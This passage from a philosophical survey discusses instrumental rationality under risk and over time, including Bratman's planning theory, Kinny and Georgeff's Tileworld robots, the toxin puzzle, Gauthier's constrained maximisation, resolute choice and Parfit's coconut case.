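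Neither person seems crazy, but the same defence is available for any pattern of choice. For any principle for choosing between prospects, we can imagine someone who strongly desires the prospects it rules out. If instrumental rationality may not criticise that desire, the principle isn't a general requirement. Thoma makes this objection to Stefánsson and Bradley as well. She sees no instrumental reason why, once chances have value in their own right, a higher chance of a good thing must be worth more than a lower one.

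Thoma doesn't endorse either view of the agent's ends. She argues that anyone who wants general principles for choice under uncertainty, whether expected utility theory or something weaker, should hold that only outcomes count. Buchak is already committed to something like this, since she holds that one prospect can be rationally preferable to another only if it is better in some state.

The second horn has difficulties too. Thoma says that instrumental rationality may still exclude extreme caution and extreme daring, and doubts that the Cookie Monster could rationally give up 99 cookies for an even chance of 100. But if a desire for cookies doesn't settle whether to keep 40, it is unclear how it settles whether to keep 99. State-wise dominance doesn't rule out the gamble, because the Cookie Monster would get one more cookie if the coin landed heads. In Buchak's framework we can even represent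 an agent who considers only the worst possible result, by setting r(p) to 0 for every probability below 1. This agent would take one cookie for certain over a 99.99% chance of a hundred. A defender of the second horn who finds that irrational has to explain why without bringing back the rule that one should maximise the average.

### Who should have separable preferences?

It is also odd for Frieda to have a preference that she may set aside whenever it would cost her money. Thoma (2017) considers what such preferences are for in *Advice for the Steady*, and argues that separability and other core requirements of decision theory apply only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. To carry out both B and C, Frieda has to take the certain million in one tree and the gamble in the other, although the options ahead of her are the same in both.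 If she wants to choose the same way whenever the same options lie ahead, doing this frustrates her desire, so she has a good instrumental reason to adopt separable preferences. She doesn't have this reason if she lacks that desire.

Others are not convinced that violating separability does the agent so little harm. Thoma cites Katie Steele (2010) and R. A. Briggs (2015) as tentative supporters of the argument from dynamic choice. Thalos mentions a different defence by Richard Pettigrew (2015), who appeals to the rationality of working with best estimates. That defence doesn't depend on decision trees or fees, but Bob could accept that $50 is the best estimate of what his coin toss would pay and still ask why he should treat the toss as if it were $50 in his hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) still described expected utility theory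 as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and listed risk aversion among four major challenges to it.

Hammond returned to the subject in the same year with an article on avoiding predictably regrettable consequences. According to Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Hammond regards it as an advance on his 1988 paper. Frieda fails a test of predictable regret if she pays the fee, because she knows in advance that it will leave her poorer whichever ticket comes up. But she passes if she keeps her money and takes the gamble, unless we also count her regret on drawing ticket 100, when she could have had a million for certain. She accepted that possibility when she preferred C to D, and an expected utility maximiser who chooses C does too.

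## What changes once an agent has adopted a means?

When Frieda reaches her last choice, she considers only what she prefers at that moment, and it makes no difference which strategy she favoured at the start. Most people don't decide this way. Someone who decides on Tuesday to take a Sunday flight has usually stopped asking by Wednesday whether to take it. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of practical reasoning around decisions of this kind. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats an intention as a distinct state of mind rather than a mixture of desires and beliefs.

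### A flight on Sunday

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, asks why we decide what to do in advance instead of waiting until we have to act. One reason he gives is that deliberating takes time, and we often have little of it when the moment comes. The other is that we need to coordinate with other people and with our own later actions.

In his example, he has decided to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Suppose a Monday morning flight would have suited him just as well, and he picked Sunday by tossing a coin.

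He now has a problem he didn't have before the toss, which is how to get to the airport on Sunday. He only has to think about ways of getting there, not about everything he might do that day. There is a limousine in the afternoon, and he could take a cab or a bus later.

He also has fewer options. He has planned to meet an old friend on Sunday afternoon, so he rules out the limousine without weighing its comfort against his friend's company. For the same reason, the flight would rule out dinner with his hosts that night. He still has the cab and the bus to choose from, and he compares them in the ordinary way, by speed, convenience and cost.

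Finally, he doesn't reopen the question unless he learns something relevant. He won't ask himself on Friday whether Monday would be better. If he reconsidered every few hours, nobody could arrange to meet him when he landed.

None of this requires him to like the Sunday flight more than he did before the toss. If someone asked him on Saturday which flight was better, he could truthfully say they were equally good and then book his cab for Sunday. He needn't think any less of the dinner, either. He now prefers a cab on Sunday to one on Monday, but only because the Sunday cab will get him to his flight, so this preference is derived.

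Once an agent has adopted a means, it can rule out options that her end alone would allow. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, consider someone who plans to buy a book. She can spend all her cash at lunch and still carry out this plan by using a credit card, unless she has already decided to pay for the book in cash. She needn't prefer cash to see that an expensive lunch would then conflict with her plan.

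Agents can revise their plans. In another of Bratman's examples, he has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If he comes to believe that he can't get in, he has to reconsider, because he can't rationally intend what he thinks is impossible. If he hears that the play is even better than he thought, he doesn't need to. The case is harder if he learns that the tickets cost more than he expected, or finds out on the way that he could hear a string quartet instead. Either discovery weakens the case for the theatre, and he might well change his mind if he stopped to think, but Bratman denies that he should always do so.

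### Two equally good routes

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a woman can drive to work by a river road or a hill road, and each takes thirty minutes on average. She picks the river road. Before she sets off, she could check the traffic on both. This takes one minute, and there is a 40% chance of finding that the hill road is two minutes faster today. Her expected gain from checking is 0.4·2 = 0.8 minutes, which is less than the cost:

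0.4·2 − 1 = −0.2

Over a hundred mornings, checking would take her 100 minutes and save her 80, so she gets to work sooner, on average, if her policy is to drive on without checking.

On forty of those mornings, she would have done better to check, since checking takes one minute and would have saved her two. Bratman calls these "would-change/worth-it" cases, in which reconsidering would change the agent's mind and be worth the effort. But she can't tell in advance which mornings these are, and trying to work it out each time would take time too. So Bratman mostly assesses *habits* of reconsidering, by how well they serve the agent's desires in the long run.

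She may do better by checking on some mornings than by never checking. Suppose she sees a line of brake lights ahead on one morning in four, and the chance that the hill road is faster rises to 80% on those mornings. Checking then saves her 0.8·2 − 1 = 0.6 minutes on average. On the other mornings, the chance falls to about 27%, and she is right to drive on without checking. If she checks only when she sees brake lights, she saves about fifteen minutes in a hundred mornings compared with never checking.

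None of this makes the river road more valuable. She had just as little reason to check the traffic before she picked a road, but now she has already picked one to follow without checking.

### When reconsidering is free

Now suppose her car shows her the traffic on both roads at a glance. Checking takes no time or effort and saves her 0.8 minutes on average, so she should look every morning and take whichever road is faster. Her earlier choice gives her no reason not to look. If the screen shows a tie, it makes no difference whether she stays or switches.

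Bratman thinks that a stable plan saves time on deliberation, but would have other benefits even if thinking took no time. If your friend knows that you seldom change your mind about lunch, he will be more willing to make plans with you and to go out of his way to keep them. Someone starting to write a long book can justify the early sacrifices to herself more easily if she knows that she won't treat every difficulty as an excuse to give up.

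But these benefits are effects of staying with a plan. If the driver has promised to pick up a colleague on the river road, switching would leave him waiting, so her preference for that road is now derived. And where the benefit comes from being reliable in general, a single lapse that nobody notices might do her no harm, and it is unclear why she should keep to her habit in that case.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart put a similar question to rule utilitarians, who judge acts by rules and rules by their consequences. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has good consequences overall, but breaking one promise, made to a dying person on a desert island, would do more good than keeping it. Smart called keeping it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman takes this objection to his own theory seriously, because he wants the theory to apply to people who try to justify both their habits and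 what they do on a particular occasion. He therefore limits the theory by requiring an agent to reconsider when it is obvious to her that doing so would be worthwhile and she has no special reason to distrust her judgment.

This is a sensible limit, but it means that a commitment of Bratman's kind is quite unlike a substantive preference over means. A driver who preferred the river road for its own sake might take it even though she could see that the hill road was a minute faster. One who is merely committed to it will miss many small improvements because she isn't looking for them, but she will take any that is free and obvious. The same goes for the political candidate who chose an honest campaign in January and sees in March that a smear now has the better chance. If switching would cost her nothing and she cares only about winning, Bratman's theory doesn't support her in staying honest.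 (Some philosophers think that a rational agent may keep to a plan even then, as in the toxin puzzle.)

### Bold and cautious robots

How often an agent should reconsider depends on her surroundings, and researchers in artificial intelligence have tested this. Bratman and colleagues had earlier sketched a machine that reasons with plans, using a filter that removes any option incompatible with what it already plans to do and an override that lets some of these options be considered anyway. If the override is too sensitive, the machine deliberates about every surprise and its plans no longer save it any work, but if it is not sensitive enough, the machine keeps to its plans when things have gone badly wrong.

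Martha Pollack, one of the three designers, then built a test environment with Marc Ringuette, described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A simulated robot moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes that appear and disappear unpredictably. The experimenter can vary how the robot reasons and how fast the grid changes.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a version of this world to compare "bold" robots, which finished a plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered after every step. They measured the share of available points each robot earned. The bold robots did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time checking plans that were still good. When the grid changed fast, the cautious robots tended to do better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better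 one had opened.

The driver's calculation has the same structure. If traffic changed so quickly that the chance of finding a faster road rose from 40% to 60%, checking would take one minute and save her 1.2 minutes on average. The robots also valued only points, not the plans they had adopted, so a preference over means can't explain why the bold ones succeeded in a slowly changing world.

Bratman suggests that Smart's objection may not trouble someone who designs such a machine. The designer can build in the habit that does best in the long run, even if the machine will sometimes persist when it would do better to stop. She doesn't have to follow the habit herself when she can see that doing so is a mistake.

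### Can a decision justify itself?

A simpler explanation of why the driver keeps to the river road seems to be that choosing it gave her a reason to take it. Bratman was the first to raise the standard objection, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*. Suppose the hill road is one minute faster and she picks the river road by mistake. If her decision added a reason as strong as saving two minutes, the river road would now be the right choice only because she had made the mistake, and any bad plan could be justified in the same way.

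Stephen White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning*, imagines deciding to rotate the square tiles in his bathroom by 90 degrees, which would leave the floor looking and working exactly as before. If this decision gave him a reason to take the means, he would have some reason to tear up the tiles, rotate them and stick them down again. Doing these things is achieving the end, so he would have given himself a reason to do something pointless just by deciding to do it.

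One could reply that he does have a reason, but that the mess and trouble far outweigh it. White has a further argument against this reply. We decide whether an end is worth pursuing partly by considering the steps it would require. If adopting the end strengthened our reasons for taking those steps, it would also strengthen the case for the end. We then couldn't compare our options properly without already knowing which one we were going to choose.

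Still, something has gone wrong when people ignore their own decisions. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but she says she has no intention of ever making one. This seems irrational whether or not the car is a good buy. If her decision isn't a reason to make an offer, what is her mistake?

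Bratman argues that intentions give us *framework reasons*. Her decision to buy the car should determine what she thinks about next and which options she considers, but she shouldn't weigh it alongside the price and the mileage. We judge her by how she reasons, and someone who makes decisions and then does nothing about them is reasoning badly. Framework reasons matter because planning in general serves our desires. They don't justify the man with the tiles, though. Bratman says it is reasonable to carry out an intention if it was reasonable to form it and has been reasonable not to reconsider it since, and it wasn't reasonable for this man to form his.

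Broome finds the fault in a combination of attitudes. Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, gives a common formulation of the requirement:

Rationality requires that [if one intends to X, and believes one will X only if one intends to Y, then one intends to Y].

Brunero imagines that he intends to swim in a race tomorrow and believes that he must intend to register online, but doesn't intend to register. The brackets make the requirement he violates a wide one, like the wide reading of Kant's principle. He can satisfy it either by intending to register or by giving up the race, so it doesn't follow that he ought to register. The man with the tiles can likewise make his attitudes coherent by leaving his floor alone, which is clearly what he should do.

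This avoids bootstrapping, but it does little to stop the driver from switching roads. The requirement covers only what she believes to be necessary, and she can get to work by either road. Once she intends to take the river road, she has to intend the left turn at the bridge as well, but she would be just as coherent if she switched to the hill road. So coherence explains why an agent has to follow through on a means she keeps, but not why she should keep it. She needn't choose a road early, either. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, a reply to his critics, Raz mentions that he decided two weeks ago to visit a friend in Covent Garden tonight. With two hours to go, he does not yet intend to take the underground, a bus or a taxi, or to walk, and this isn't irrational.

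Raz also argues that Broome's original account brings bootstrapping back. Broome had held that we *ought* to be coherent, and so have a reason to be. The man with the tiles would then have a reason either to drop his plan or to tear up the floor. Tearing up the floor is one way to satisfy that reason, so Raz concludes that the man would have some reason to tear it up.

Broome offers a counterexample to this kind of inference. You have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, and a good lunch is on the table. Killing yourself would also prevent hunger, but you have no reason at all to do that. Raz replies, much as he does about killing the old don, that there may be such a reason, though a vastly outweighed one. Many people will side with Broome about the lunch. But as Raz reports, Broome had by then stopped claiming that we ought to be coherent and spoke only of what rationality *requires*.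 If a requirement need not give us a reason, Raz's argument lacks its starting premise. Broome then has to explain why we should care about being coherent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as an unsettled question. Bratman asks something similar about his own norms in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017).

On Raz's account, reasons to take a means come from the value of what it would help us do, whether or not we have decided to do it. In his example, Annabel has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old because she has a reason to feed him, even though she cares only about her career. A would-be murderer has no reason to buy poison, however firmly he has decided to kill. Raz adds to his principle about alternative plans that we have a reason to take the steps in a plan only if we are following that plan. The driver therefore has a reason to turn left at the bridge if she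 is taking the river road, but not if she is taking the hill road. Her choice of road affects which steps she has a reason to take, but it can't make a pointless trip worthwhile.

White reaches a similar result from his principle that we should take a means for the sake of its end. In his example, he has a free afternoon and two worthwhile ways to spend it. He could visit his friend Gilly, who lives to the north across the river, or see a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. White says he has a reason to cross the river *in order to visit Gilly*. On a simpler view, he has a reason to do whatever a worthwhile end requires, so he has a reason to cross the river even if he is on his way to the exhibition and would have to turn round again. On White's view, once he has chosen the exhibition, he considers only ways of getting there, and he has no reason to walk north to reach a museum in the south.

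Choosing an end limits which means are eligible without making any of them more attractive. If two streets lead south to the museum, both are still eligible and the agent has to pick one. Picking a street then limits the agent's next steps in the same way. The agent should now consider steps along that street, even though the other one is just as good.

### Misers, golf clubs and tolls

People also persist with a means for reasons unrelated to a plan. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observes that money is worth only what it will buy, yet many people come to want it for itself, and may want to have it more than to spend it. He says the same of power and fame, and argues that virtue can become an end in this way too. He thinks that such people still want happiness, and that having money has become part of it for them.

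We can tell a miser from someone who is merely committed to a means by taking away the original end. If the driver's office is closed today, she loses interest in the river road. The miser goes on saving even when he knows he will never buy anything. Reconsidering also affects them differently. Even if the miser could reconsider repeatedly without any time or effort, he would still choose the money because he now wants it. The candidate might become like the miser after ten honest campaigns. She would then prefer the honest campaign even when a smear had the same chance of winning, but honest campaigning would have become one of her ends. Mill explains such changes by association, not by reasoning, so a means–end reasoner need not change in this way just by working out how to get what she wants.

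Sunk costs, by contrast, give an agent no reason to keep using the means it has adopted. Suppose the driver has paid a non-refundable toll for the river road. A mile further on, she learns that she would arrive ten minutes sooner if she turned round and took the hill road, which is free. If she stays on the river road because she has paid the toll, she is counting a cost that is the same whichever road she takes.

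Past spending can still matter in an ordinary way. Raz points out that someone who has bought golf clubs would have to spend more money to take up tennis, which makes switching less sensible. Suppose her clubs cost $400 and she can't resell them, a racket would cost $150, and the extra enjoyment she would now get from tennis is worth $100 to her. If she switches, she is $50 worse off, so she should stay with golf. If a friend gives her a racket, she gains $100 by switching. The $400 doesn't affect either calculation. If she turned down tennis even with a free racket because of what she had paid for the clubs, she would be making the driver's mistake about the toll.

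An agent can be committed to a means without having spent anything on it. The driver paid nothing when she picked her road, and her habit of driving on serves her just as well as if she had paid. If she is merely committed, she stays on the river road because she doesn't reopen the question of which road to take. If she stays because of a toll she has paid, she may have reopened that question and compared the two roads carefully, but still got the answer wrong.

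## Can it be rational to keep to a plan that no longer serves the end best?

Bratman's theory doesn't require the candidate to stay honest in March if she cares only about winning and can switch freely. But suppose that a newspaper editor decides in January whom to endorse and can't take the endorsement back. He will back her only if he believes that she intends to campaign honestly, and she is no good at fooling him. With his endorsement, she has an 80% chance of winning if she campaigns honestly and a 90% chance if she smears her opponent. Without it, her chances are 60% and 70%.

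Suppose too that this is her last race, so she has no reputation to protect. In March the smear will be the better means, whether or not she has the endorsement. If she knows in January that she will choose it, she can't sincerely intend to be honest. The editor will see this and withhold the endorsement, leaving her with a 70% chance of winning. A candidate who would keep to an honest plan gets the endorsement and an 80% chance. So she would do better if she were someone who kept to a plan even when it no longer served her end best, although keeping to it in March would lower her chance by ten points.

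### A million dollars for an intention

The purest case of this kind is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka invented in 1983. In the version retold in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994), a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account if he believes at midnight tonight that you sincerely intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, and nothing you do in the morning will affect the money.

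If a day's illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000, your results are worth:

| | You drink | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to drink | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You didn't intend to drink | −$10,000 | $0 |

Whatever you intended, you are $10,000 better off if you don't drink the toxin. You can work this out tonight, so you expect not to drink it, and you can't intend to do what you are sure you won't do. You therefore get nothing, although you would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars.

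Kavka thought it couldn't be rational to drink. Gauthier disagrees, and asks you to imagine that before midnight someone could strap you to a couch and put a tube in your mouth, with a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. If this convinced the scholar, you would surely accept a wretched night for the million. Simply making up your mind to drink would be better still, because you would get the money and a night's sleep. Kavka's defender can agree that making up your mind would be best if you could do it, and deny only that drinking would be rational when the time comes. Gauthier answers that on this view a rational agent has to get around her own rationality to get what she wants.

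### When it pays to be a cooperator

People often decide how to treat us by judging what we intend. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier studied this using the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A *straightforward maximiser* always defects. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with anyone she believes is also a constrained maximiser and defects against everyone else.

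If players could read each other perfectly, constrained maximisers would get 3 from one another and never lose to a defector. In practice they make mistakes. Let half the population be constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and cooperate, and otherwise both defect. When one of them meets a defector, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability *q*, and he exploits her. The average payoffs are:

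constrained maximiser: ½·[3p + (1 − p)] + ½·(1 − q) = 1 + p − 0.5q

defector: ½·[4q + (1 − q)] + ½·1 = 1 + 1.5q

The constrained maximiser does better than the defector when p, her chance of recognising another constrained maximiser, is more than twice q, her chance of mistaking a defector for one. If p is 80% and q is 20%, she averages 1.7 and the defector averages 1.3. If p is 60% and q is 40%, she averages 1.4 and the defector averages 1.6.

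The condition also depends on how many other people are constrained maximisers. If their share is *r*, she does better when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/(2r). If one in ten people is a constrained maximiser, p must be more than six times q. Even if nearly everyone is, p must be more than one and a half times q. So a means–end reasoner has grounds to acquire the disposition in some communities but not others.

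None of this shows that cooperating gives the agent more on any particular occasion. A constrained maximiser who has correctly recognised another could get 4 by defecting but gets only 3 by cooperating. Gauthier needed the further claim that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition it was rational to adopt.

Duncan MacIntosh (1991) argues in *Preference's Progress* that this claim does not solve the problem. Once the other player has read your character and cooperated, your disposition to cooperate can do you no more good. The most advantageous disposition is then the one to defect, so by Gauthier's own standard you should adopt it and defect. The other player can foresee this and won't cooperate in the first place. You could prevent this by making your disposition irrevocable, but then you would cooperate because you had no choice, like the person strapped to the couch.

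### Judging the way of deliberating

Gauthier changed the basis of his theory in *Assure and Threaten*. In a story he adapts from Hume, two farmers would each do better if they harvested together. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and the other's a week later. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he has no particular feelings about his neighbour. Once she has helped him, helping her in return would take effort and gain him nothing. She knows this, so she doesn't help, and both harvest alone.

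Gauthier thinks the first farmer has mistaken how his reasons depend on his aim. The farmer judges each act by what it will do for him from then on. Gauthier would have him first judge *ways of deliberating* by how well using them serves his aim, and then judge acts by whether the best way of deliberating supports them. A way of deliberating can serve his aim through the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends. If he deliberates in a way that allows him to keep his word, he can sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help her, and so get his harvest in. That is the better way for him to deliberate, so it is rational for him to help her afterwards, even though he would then be better off packing for Florida.

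He could do better still by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but he can't plan to do this, because an assurance he already intends to break isn't sincere.

Gauthier holds that an agent should keep a commitment only if she expects to end up better off by keeping it than if she had never made one. The toxin drinker meets this condition, because $990,000 is more than nothing. So does our candidate, who has 80% instead of the 70% she would have had without the endorsement. But threats usually don't meet it. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farmers share a lane, and one threatens to let it go to ruin if the other stops helping to maintain it. If the threat doesn't work and he carries it out, he has no lane, when he could have had one by doing all the work himself. Carrying out the threat would therefore be irrational, and a rational farmer who knows this can't sincerely make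 it. Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence with the reasoning he now gives up.

The limit also excludes some useful assurances. Suppose exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to a farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, and harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to offer it. But if it turns out to be worth 0, keeping his word will leave him worse off than if he had never given it. He can therefore sincerely promise to help only if things go well. His neighbour would refuse that promise, because it is worth 8 to her and she can get 9 without him. She would accept an unconditional promise, which is worth 10 to her, but he can't sincerely make one.

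Gauthier's solution is to let the farmer adopt a *policy* of giving such assurances. The farmer can then keep an assurance that turns out badly, as long as the policy as a whole leaves him better off than having no policy. Similarly, a firm can punish a price-cutter at a loss if its policy of doing so has been worthwhile. Gauthier excludes "apocalyptic" threats, because carrying one out would lose more than the policy could ever have gained. He also admits that no way of deliberating will lead to the best life as judged from every point in that life, because an agent's reasonable expectations change over time.

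### What is the resolute candidate thinking?

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Bruno Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, explains it using three conditions that McClennen formulated. Two are much like Hammond's: the agent should aim for the same outcome however her choices are arranged, and she should treat each point she reaches as a fresh start. McClennen calls the second of these separability, meaning separability between moments rather than between states of the world. The third condition is that the rest of an acceptable plan must still be acceptable when she reaches it.

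An agent whose preferences are stable and otherwise orthodox can meet all three conditions. Our candidate can't while her January intention affects the editor. If she could settle everything at once in January, she would choose the endorsement and an honest campaign, but if she chose afresh in March, she would choose the smear. A sophisticated chooser keeps the fresh-start condition, foresees the smear and does without the endorsement, while a resolute chooser gives up that condition and runs the honest campaign.

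Philosophers disagree about what the resolute candidate's attitudes are in March. She may have come to prefer the honest campaign because she planned it. It is unclear whether McClennen holds a view like this. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, thought he might, but left open whether McClennen's agents change their preferences or merely resolve to act differently. MacIntosh himself argues that they should change their preferences.

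On Gauthier's account, her preferences have not changed. If asked in March, she would say that the smear campaign was more likely to win, and she would regret giving up those ten points. She runs the honest campaign anyway, because when she deliberates she considers only options compatible with her commitment.

A defender of sophisticated choice thinks she is irrational in March unless she made the smear impossible beforehand, for example by handing the campaign to a manager who never smears and whom she can't dismiss. If that satisfied the editor, it would be worth doing as long as it lost her fewer than ten points. But she would then have no choice to make in March, so she wouldn't be choosing an honest campaign.

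Only the first account, in which the candidate acquires new preferences, gives her a substantive preference over means. The candidate with a manager prefers hiring him because it gets her the endorsement, so her preference is derived. Gauthier's candidate is committed to a means strongly enough to outweigh a difference in effectiveness, but she doesn't prefer the means she uses. The candidate with new preferences does prefer the honest campaign, although it is less likely to win. Whether this counts as a preference over *means* depends on which ends we measure it against. Relative to her original end of winning, she prefers a worse means. But MacIntosh holds that she now wants to keep her commitment for its own sake, so keeping it has become one of her ends.

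### The coconut

Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* tests Gauthier's original theory with a story about a man and a woman on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. The man keeps threatening to explode a bomb unless the woman serves him. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and she does. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut.

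It was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, she should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this. He later added a condition: she must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. Her imminent death seems to show that it didn't.

Parfit then changes the story so that she would have died years ago if she hadn't learned to ignore threats. She has gained more life from the disposition than she is about to lose, so it passes Gauthier's new test, which again implies that she should let herself be blown up. To remove any doubt that she wants to live, Parfit has a rescue party land on the beach, so she will soon be free if she hands over the coconut. It is very hard to see why she should die out of loyalty to a disposition that was once useful.

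Parfit's reply does not take account of Gauthier's most recent work, but the revised story seems to count against the 1994 theory too. A policy of ignoring threats that has saved her life is better than no policy, even if following it today kills her. It is therefore rational, by Gauthier's comparison, for her to follow the policy.

Another of Parfit's examples is less of a problem for the later theory. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who saw him take it, realises that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This does no good, but it results from a very advantageous state of mind, so it was rational on Gauthier's original view. On the later theory it need not be rational, since burning the manuscripts doesn't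 keep any commitment.

Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. Gauthier objects that rationality would then sometimes be a curse. Parfit accepts this, and points out that bad reasoning about facts could also benefit the reasoner. A demon might reward people for believing that no act is rational unless the person doing it is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. The belief would then be worth having even though it was false.

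### Coming to want what one has planned

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) now calls the objection to constrained maximisation the "reversion problem", and he raises it against the 1994 theory too. After the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer can ask again which intention would be best for him to form and carry out, and it is now an intention not to help. MacIntosh traces the problem to the farmer's original desires. They haven't changed, so they still give him reason to form whichever intention serves them best at the moment, and that intention changes once the neighbour has helped.

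His remedy keeps the ordinary rule that it is rational to do whatever best serves the desires one has when one acts:

1. Other people sometimes respond to what we want, so we can satisfy our present desires better by having different ones.
2. In such cases, our present desires give us reason to replace them.
3. Once we have replaced them, keeping the commitment serves the desires we have, so it is rational to keep it.

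MacIntosh's main example is a leader who wants as little harm done to anyone as possible. An enemy will probably attack unless she would retaliate, but retaliating would only add to the deaths. He thinks she should come to prefer retaliation, but only against attackers whom her readiness to retaliate had made less likely to attack. If deterrence fails, she has no reason to abandon the preference. MacIntosh explains that she adopted it as a means of preventing harm, but now wants retaliation for its own sake rather than as a means.

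We usually want something because we like what it is or what it leads to. MacIntosh adds that we can also have reason to want something because *wanting it* leads to something we like. If he is right, a means–end reasoner could reason her way into a new end just by seeing that having it would lead to something she likes, whereas Mill's miser came to love money through association.

One objection is that nobody can change their desires like this at will. To get the million, you would have to want by midnight to drink the toxin, and still want to at eight, when the money is already in the bank. You might need a hypnotist or a pill. MacIntosh thinks a fully rational agent would need neither. When she sees that an act will get her what she wants, she comes to want to do it, and he thinks her deeper desires would respond to reasons in the same way. We can't come to believe something just because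 someone will pay us to, but he replies that belief has to follow the evidence, and that a Humean recognises no similar standard for basic desires.

This seems a fair reply to a Humean, although it doesn't show that anyone's desires work like this. Under MacIntosh's rule, the woman with the coconut should still keep it if she has come to value defying threats for its own sake, and values it more than her life. A Humean can't fault her, because she is serving the desires she has. Anyone who is sure she would be making a mistake has to reject either MacIntosh's argument or the Humean view of desires it relies on.

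### How it will look afterwards

Bratman proposed a different test in the 1990s, based on how the agent will see her decision once the plan is over. Suppose a woman resolves to have only one glass of wine at dinner so that she can work afterwards. After the first glass, she would rather have a second. Later in the evening, she will be glad if she kept to her plan and sorry if she didn't. Bratman thinks this can make it rational for her to stop at one glass, even though she would prefer another at the time.

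The toxin drinker fails the test. At noon, ill and with a million dollars in her account, she will wish she hadn't drunk the toxin, and if she hadn't, she would have had nothing to regret. Bratman therefore agrees with Kavka that she shouldn't drink it. Our candidate also fails if she cares only about winning, because she will regret the ten points she gave up by campaigning honestly.

These verdicts match what most people think about the wine and toxin cases. But what someone regrets depends on what she compares. At noon the drinker could compare drinking with not drinking and be sorry she drank, or compare her whole plan with having made no plan and find that she is $990,000 better off. Gauthier thinks the second comparison matters, and the drinker needs some reason besides regret to choose the first. MacIntosh's agents would pass the test easily, because the leader who retaliates looks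 back with her new desires and has nothing to regret.

### Is a way of choosing right because it works?

Gauthier and McClennen both argue that agents who choose in the way they propose do better than orthodox agents, and that this shows it is rational to choose that way. Parfit reports a flaw that Shelly Kagan found in an early version of this argument. Gauthier began from the standard theory, on which an act is rational if it is expected to be best for the agent. He argued that it would be best for us to believe his theory instead. But if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe.

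Gauthier later dropped that starting point, but Verbeek thinks the appeal to success is still a mistake. He draws on David Velleman, who held that theoretical reasoning must determine which way of choosing is correct, just as it determines whether a belief is true. On this view, using success to decide the matter assumes the answer. Verbeek hesitates to call this begging the question, since a pragmatist will say that success is the right test. But he thinks the toxin puzzle shows what is odd about that test. Resolute people get the million because the scholar rewards people for being resolute, and not just because resoluteness picks out good plans.

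Verbeek also describes choices in which success can't be the test, because the agent's preferences don't determine which outcome is best. In one of them, a woman wants to keep her greatest possible regret as small as she can. She has three lotteries, whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret, with all three available | Greatest regret, with only A and C |
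|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | not available |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

Suppose someone who cares about regret has to choose among three lotteries, A, B and C. Her regret is the difference between what she wins and the most she could have won in the same event. With all three lotteries available, she prefers A. But she has to choose in two stages. She can take B now, or give it up and choose between A and C later, when she will prefer C because B is gone. If she considers only her present preference at each stage, she will give up B to get A and end up with C, the lottery she liked least at the start. If she is sophisticated, she will foresee this and take B. Verbeek thinks she should be resolute, giving up B and then taking A, because the lotteries she could have had still matter to someone who cares about regret.

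Verbeek doesn't always recommend resoluteness. Someone who plans to try an addictive drug once and then stop should foresee that he won't stop, and so should not start. A boy who finds girls repulsive, but has noticed that older boys feel differently, should let his tastes change rather than enrol in a military academy to protect them. Verbeek concludes that success is relevant to whether a way of choosing is justified, but is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the right way to choose depends on the details of the case.

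His examples are persuasive, but a strict instrumentalist can't use all of them. Verbeek acknowledges that the verdict about the boy goes beyond instrumental rationality, since it involves criticising what the boy now wants. The examples also differ from our candidate's problem, because her preferences don't change between January and March and she can rank every outcome by her chance of winning. Velleman's objection applies to her, but in her case there is no indeterminacy about which outcome is best.

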